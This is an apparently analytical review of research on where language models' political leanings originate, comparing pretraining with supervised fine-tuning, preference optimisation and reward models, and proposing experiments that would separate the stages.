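Comparing a base model with its chat version can't show whether post-training creates a left lean or selects a left-leaning persona the model learned in pretraining, because the answers move left in both cases.

*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) gives some support to the idea that post-training selects from what a model learned in pretraining. It reports that base models already represent five kinds of moral concern as separate directions in their activations, and post-training strengthens or weakens these directions but does not create them. However, a model can represent a moral concern without favouring it, just as it can write like a Republican without doing so by default.

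### Supervised fine-tuning and a model's stances

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed models through post-training to see when their stances changed. They fine-tuned each of four base models, two from the Llama 3 family and two from Qwen 3, on two popular datasets. The English portion of WildChat, a collection of real conversations between users and GPT-3.5, supplied about 256,000 training examples. Alpaca supplied about 47,000, which an older OpenAI model had generated from a small set of human-written examples.

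The researchers tracked stances with 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics such as abortion, immigration and the death penalty. At every checkpoint, the model answered each question five times. GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or was neutral. Its labels matched the researchers' judgement on 92 of 100 sampled answers.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) quickly moved the models' stances toward those in the training data. The relevant WildChat examples were 72% neutral, and training on them made the smaller Llama model 38 percentage points more likely to answer neutrally about immigration. Nearly all of that change came in the first 9% of training. The relevant Alpaca examples were 67% supportive, and training on them raised support for immigration by 15 points while barely changing the neutral share. The smaller Qwen model also became more neutral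 with WildChat and more supportive with Alpaca.

This is good evidence for installation, since the same base model acquired different stances from different example answers. But the shift to neutrality may conceal an opinion without removing it, because a model that has learned to decline political questions could still lean left when it answers one. Bhatia and colleagues examined 500 of WildChat's neutral examples and found that 62% were refusals and 38% were balanced discussions. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) also found more neutral answers in the chat versions of three model families, with the share rising from 3.1% to 22.1% for Gemma, from 0% to 11.4% for Llama and from 5.1% to 16.2% for Qwen.

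Alpaca's effect is hard to place on a left-right axis. On seven of the 11 topics, including immigration and climate action, support is the left-leaning position in American politics, so a dataset full of agreeable answers could make a model look left-wing. Bhatia and colleagues link Alpaca's skew to the agreeable tone of machine-written training data. The death penalty would be a useful check, because support for it is usually the conservative position.

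The example answers in both datasets also came from earlier OpenAI models. If those models had picked up a leaning from their own pretraining corpora, SFT could pass it on to a new model. In an experiment, SFT would then appear to have installed the leaning, although the opinions originally came from web text.

### Why common preference data changed little

Bhatia and colleagues next applied preference optimisation to the fine-tuned models, using PPO, DPO and SimPO. PPO is a reinforcement learning algorithm used in RLHF, and SimPO resembles DPO but has no penalty for moving away from the starting model. They trained on two standard datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, each with about 61,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

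The paper concludes that preference optimisation caused little or no change in the model's leaning, and it gives a convincing reason. In most pairs, the preferred and rejected answers took nearly the same stance and differed mainly in length, tone or style. In the idealised formula for preference optimisation, left-leaning and right-leaning answers would then receive almost equal rewards, and the log-odds between them would stay nearly the same as after SFT.

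For the same reason, a count of political documents in preference data is of limited use. Left-leaning documents far outnumber right-leaning ones in Olmo 3's DPO data, but if both answers in a pair lean left, training on that pair does little to shift the model in either direction. The similar skew in Olmo 3's SFT data is more likely to matter, because SFT trains a model to imitate the answers themselves.

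"Little or no change" is a slight exaggeration. The table shows how three stances changed after training on UltraFeedback. Each figure is the change in the probability of support minus the change in the probability of opposition, so a positive number means a move to the left.

| Issue | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +0.04 | +0.01 | +0.11 |
| Immigration | +0.11 | −0.08 | +0.19 |
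| Climate action | +0.21 | −0.09 | +0.30 |

A rise of 0.30 is substantial on a scale from −1 to +1. UltraFeedback's ratings measure helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction following, none of which is a political aim. PPO and SimPO still moved all three stances to the left. Three issues are too few to show a general lean, and DPO moved the stances on two of them slightly to the right.

### Widening the gap between preferred and rejected answers

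To find out whether the algorithms or the data caused the small changes, Bhatia and colleagues built a dataset with a strong political contrast. For each of 9,453 prompts, a large Qwen model wrote one answer supporting a position and one opposing it. The supportive answer was always labeled as preferred in one version of the dataset and as rejected in the other.

DPO now had large effects on the smaller Llama model after SFT on WildChat. On abortion, it raised the probability of a supportive answer by 84 percentage points with the first version, and the probability of an opposing answer by 90 points with the second. On immigration, the increases were 53 and 46 points. PPO changed the immigration probabilities by at most 8 points, and SimPO by at most 15.

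The researchers attribute these differences to the algorithms. PPO penalises departures from the starting model, and SimPO largely stops adjusting once the preferred answer is ahead by a set margin. But they also ran DPO with a learning rate 20 times higher than for the other two. The learning rate sets the size of each training adjustment, so this may explain some of DPO's greater effect.

PPO can also change earlier stances. The paper reports that, in models that began with SFT on Alpaca, PPO raised opposition to immigration by 37 points when opposing answers were preferred. But it gives identical figures for Llama and Qwen, so at least one set is probably a mistake.

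SFT's importance in this study therefore depends on what common datasets contain. If a developer's raters consistently preferred one side's answers, the preference stage could also change a model's politics.

### Reward models that learned to prefer true statements

Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) looked for the part of post-training that might cause a left lean in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*. They tested reward models, which score answers during preference optimisation, on 13,855 pairs of political statements written by GPT-3.5. Each pair had a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic and in a similar style. Three published reward models trained on ordinary human preferences all gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average.

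Human raters may bring their politics with them, so the researchers then trained reward models simply to prefer true statements to false ones. They used Pythia base models of three sizes and four datasets:

- science questions (SciQ)
- claims based on Wikipedia (FEVER)
- questions designed to draw out false answers (TruthfulQA)
- 4,000 obvious facts and falsehoods written by GPT-4 and Gemini

Of the 12 resulting models, 11 scored left-leaning statements higher on average, and the larger models usually leaned further left.

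One explanation is that the datasets contain hidden political content. Fulay and colleagues searched for it with keywords and GPT-3.5, and found political material in about 2% of TruthfulQA and less than 1% of the other datasets, including 35 climate change questions in SciQ. They removed this material before training, but the models still leaned left. The search may have missed facts with an indirect political meaning, but overlooked science questions seem unlikely to explain the models' strongest left-leaning preference, which was on labour unions.

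The researchers also considered writing style. If words such as "not" were more common in both falsehoods and right-leaning statements, a reward model could score right-leaning statements lower for their wording alone. To check this, they trained a simple model that uses only short word sequences. It leaned the same way as the Pythia models on the machine-written facts, so style may explain that result, but it did not clearly match them on the other three datasets.

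Another possibility is that the base model had already learned to associate factual writing with left-leaning opinions, so training it to reward factual writing also led it to reward those opinions. The stronger lean in larger models fits this explanation, since they learn more of the associations in their training text. It would also explain how post-training can bring out a leaning that is hard to see in the base model, as with Pythia, whose own answers had the least consistent lean in the comparison by Ceron and colleagues. But every Pythia model was trained on the same corpus, so the experiment cannot show whether a different corpus would have changed the result.

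The last explanation is that left-leaning statements are more often accurate. Fulay and colleagues cite research on partisan differences in trust in science and susceptibility to misinformation, but they did not check the accuracy of their political statements. Differences between voters are also weak evidence about sentences that GPT-3.5 wrote. Accuracy could plausibly matter on climate change, where the left-leaning side agrees with the scientific consensus. It is a much less natural explanation for the result on labour unions, or for the models' preference for the conservative side on the death penalty and, slightly, on taxation, because those disputes depend heavily on values.

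The learned association seems the most plausible of these four explanations, though this judgement rests more on gaps in the other three than on the experiment's results. To test the explanations further, fact-checkers could rate the statements so that researchers could repeat the comparison using only pairs that are equally accurate. Researchers could also train the same models to prefer the false statements. If those models still leaned left, the cause would probably be how GPT-3.5 wrote the pairs rather than anything to do with truth.

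### Models trained to take a side

Developers can deliberately move a model's politics with very little text. For a 2024 study, Rozado made LeftWingGPT and RightWingGPT by fine-tuning an OpenAI model on magazine articles, book excerpts and machine-written answers from each side. The left-leaning text came to about 7.6 million tokens and the right-leaning text to about 6.8 million. Each model scored on the intended side in political orientation tests.

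Olmo 3's main pretraining run included roughly 120 billion tokens of right-leaning text, about 18,000 times as much as RightWingGPT's fine-tuning data. If the OpenAI model was pretrained on anything like that amount, it had little need to learn conservatism from a few thousand articles. The fine-tuning more likely taught it to favor a conservative voice it had already learned, as the selection account predicts.

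*PoliTune* (Agiza, Mostagir and Reda, 2024) used DPO to move small open models towards a chosen ideology, with preference data that a larger model had helped to select and write. The result agrees with the finding in *Value Drifts* that DPO has a strong effect when the two answers in a pair clearly differ in their politics.

Commercial attempts have had mixed results. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* describes Gab's chatbot as one of several that conservative companies built to counter liberal bias. In the Washington Post's test, Gab's Arya gave left-only answers far more often than right-only ones, while Grok gave a nearly even mix. Rozado's results suggest that Arya's developers could have moved it further right. They may have relied on instructions instead of retraining, or trained it on too few political examples.

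Grok later appeared to lean strongly to the right. In October 2026, the design studio Convovo asked two models to name one candidate to vote for in each of nearly 500 American elections. According to IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races*, Grok 4.7 chose Republicans 92% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol chose Democrats 97% of the time. Convovo used the companies' developer interfaces and told the models not to hedge. The consumer versions of ChatGPT and Grok declined to answer the same question.

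Both models searched the web before answering, so their recommendations do not directly measure what they learned in training. Grok cited a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% of its answers and the website of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, in 23%. GPT often used Wikipedia, the Associated Press and Reddit. Miyazaki and Thompson (2026) point out in *Inside AI's election news diet* that a model has to go online for current information about a race because its training ends well before polling day.

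Convovo's leader, Tapan Parikh, repeated the test on 30 races with web search turned off. GPT chose the Democrat in 24 races and the Republican in one, and declined to choose in five. Grok declined in 27 and chose the Democrat in the other three. Parikh concluded that GPT's preference is "in the weights", meaning the numbers that training adjusts, while Grok's depends on what it searches for.

That seems right for GPT, at least in this sample, but it doesn't show which stage was responsible, because pretraining and post-training both adjust the weights. For Grok, the choice of search terms and sources could come from post-training or from instructions that users don't see. Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d'Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the researchers found additional hidden instructions in some of Grok's requests.

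### Why easy steering does not reveal the origin

These experiments show that deliberate partisan training on a few million tokens can override whatever leaning a model had before. People sometimes conclude that post-training must therefore be the source of the usual left lean. But developers of mainstream assistants do not normally fine-tune them on thousands of partisan articles, so the experiments do not show what ordinary post-training does.

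Experiments showing that post-training can shift a model's political leaning don't establish that post-training is its source. Continued pretraining on partisan text also shifts models, so the same reasoning would make pretraining the source. Each experiment shows only that one stage can have an effect. A model's leaning could still be inherited from pretraining, installed by post-training, or selected by post-training from leanings already present.

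Steering would reveal more about a base model's leaning if researchers measured how much of it the model needs. They could fine-tune copies of the model on mirrored left-leaning and right-leaning answers in different proportions, then find the mixture that produces balanced answers to new questions. If that mixture had to contain 60% right-leaning answers, the base model presumably leaned left. The two sets of answers would need to be equally clear and well written, which would be difficult to achieve.

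Another approach is to teach a model to express opinions without teaching it any political ones. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) did something close to this by fine-tuning a model on firm opinions about sports teams. The model's political answers changed on many questions, but in no clear partisan direction. If the original model had been suppressing a strong left lean, we might expect the new opinions to be mostly left-wing. The result is only weak evidence against a suppressed lean, because the fine-tuned models sometimes contradicted themselves and the original model had already been through post-training.

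### The experiment that would separate the stages

The origin of the lean could be settled much more directly by varying both stages in one experiment. Researchers would pretrain base models on corpora with different political balances, then give each of them the same two kinds of post-training. With two corpora and two kinds of post-training, this makes four chat models. The three accounts predict different results:

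| Account | Different corpus, same post-training | Same corpus, different post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Inheritance | The leaning changes | The leaning stays about the same |
| Installation | The leaning stays about the same | The leaning changes |
| Selection | The leaning changes, by an amount that depends on the post-training | The leaning changes, by an amount that depends on the corpus |

Call the corpora A and B and the kinds of post-training X and Y, and let A_X be the leaning of the model that received A and then X. The selection account predicts that this quantity, known as the interaction, is not zero:

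(A_X − B_X) − (A_Y − B_Y)

The leaning should be measured in log-odds rather than percentages, because percentages cannot go above 100, and that limit can make pretraining and post-training appear to interact when they don't. If the effects of the two stages add, as the idealised preference formula implies, the interaction in log-odds is 0.

A third corpus would sharpen the test of selection. It could contain the same numbers of left-leaning and right-leaning documents as corpus A, but with more of the right-leaning ones written in a courteous, expository style and more of the left-leaning ones written like forum posts. If ordinary post-training moved a model trained on this corpus to the right, the cause would be the link between tone and opinion, not the number of documents on each side.

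No published study appears to have done all of this for political leaning, but several have done parts of it. *Value Drifts* trained four base models separately on each of two SFT datasets, and stances moved in the direction of the SFT data in both model families. But the base models' pretraining corpora were not chosen for their political differences, and Bhatia and colleagues explicitly leave the role of pretraining to later work.

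*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) comes closest to the political question. It selected 200 survey questions that most Democrats and most Republicans answered differently, and trained Llama, Qwen and OLMo models on group opinions like these. The three families ended up with nearly identical party scores on the questions used in training. The same post-training can therefore produce the same opinions in different base models, but this is expected when the training supplies the answers. Questions on unrelated political subjects would better test whether differences between the base models survive.

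In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) studied cognitive biases, such as letting an irrelevant number influence an estimate. They fine-tuned OLMo 7B and T5 11B on both their own and each other's instruction data, three times per combination. Across 32 biases, models with the same base resembled one another more than models with the same instruction data did. On a measure of how well the models form groups, where 1 is perfect, grouping by base scored 0.10 and grouping by instruction data 0.03.

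Both scores are low, so neither factor explains the pattern well. OLMo and T5 also differ in size and design, so "pretraining" here covers much more than the corpus. The researchers used LoRA, which may have limited what fine-tuning could change because it trains a small set of added numbers and leaves the original model fixed. They found the same pattern in fully fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 and Mistral, so LoRA is probably not the whole explanation.

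This result and *Value Drifts* measure different things, which explains their apparent conflict. The example answers in WildChat and Alpaca often take or avoid a stance on political topics, and a model can copy that directly. Instruction data rarely demonstrate a cognitive bias so openly, so habits from pretraining can have more influence. Political leaning could follow either pattern, depending on how many political examples post-training includes.

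Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, used the same preference data with different starting models. On a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever in one word, reward models built on Llama tended to give higher scores to words about individual achievement and independence, such as "freedom", while those built on Gemma tended to give higher scores to words about relationships, such as "love". The pretrained versions of Llama and Gemma already differed in the same way.

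Christian and colleagues then trained Llama and Gemma reward models on identical data. The gap narrowed early in training but remained after 77,000 preference pairs. About 100,000 pairs removed most of it, but did not close the gap between Qwen and the other two. This is fairly strong evidence that a preference from pretraining can affect the scores that later guide post-training. But the reward models started from chat versions, so the developers' own post-training may have contributed to the gap. The difference between "freedom" and "love" also doesn't correspond neatly to left and right.

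*Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) kept the earlier training constant and varied the post-training. It started with a model that had learned compassion for animals in midtraining. Further training on general helpfulness weakened this value, while training on coding preserved it. A political leaning might therefore persist after one company's post-training but weaken after another's, even if both started with the same base model.

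Varying the training corpus in such an experiment is also becoming easier. *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026) further trained copies of the same models on 52,304 political articles from either Wikipedia or Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by Grok. Both sets cover the same subjects, so the choice of topics is unlikely to explain a difference between the copies. The study measures how readily models adopt a debating partner's position, but researchers could give the same copies identical post-training and ask them ordinary policy questions.
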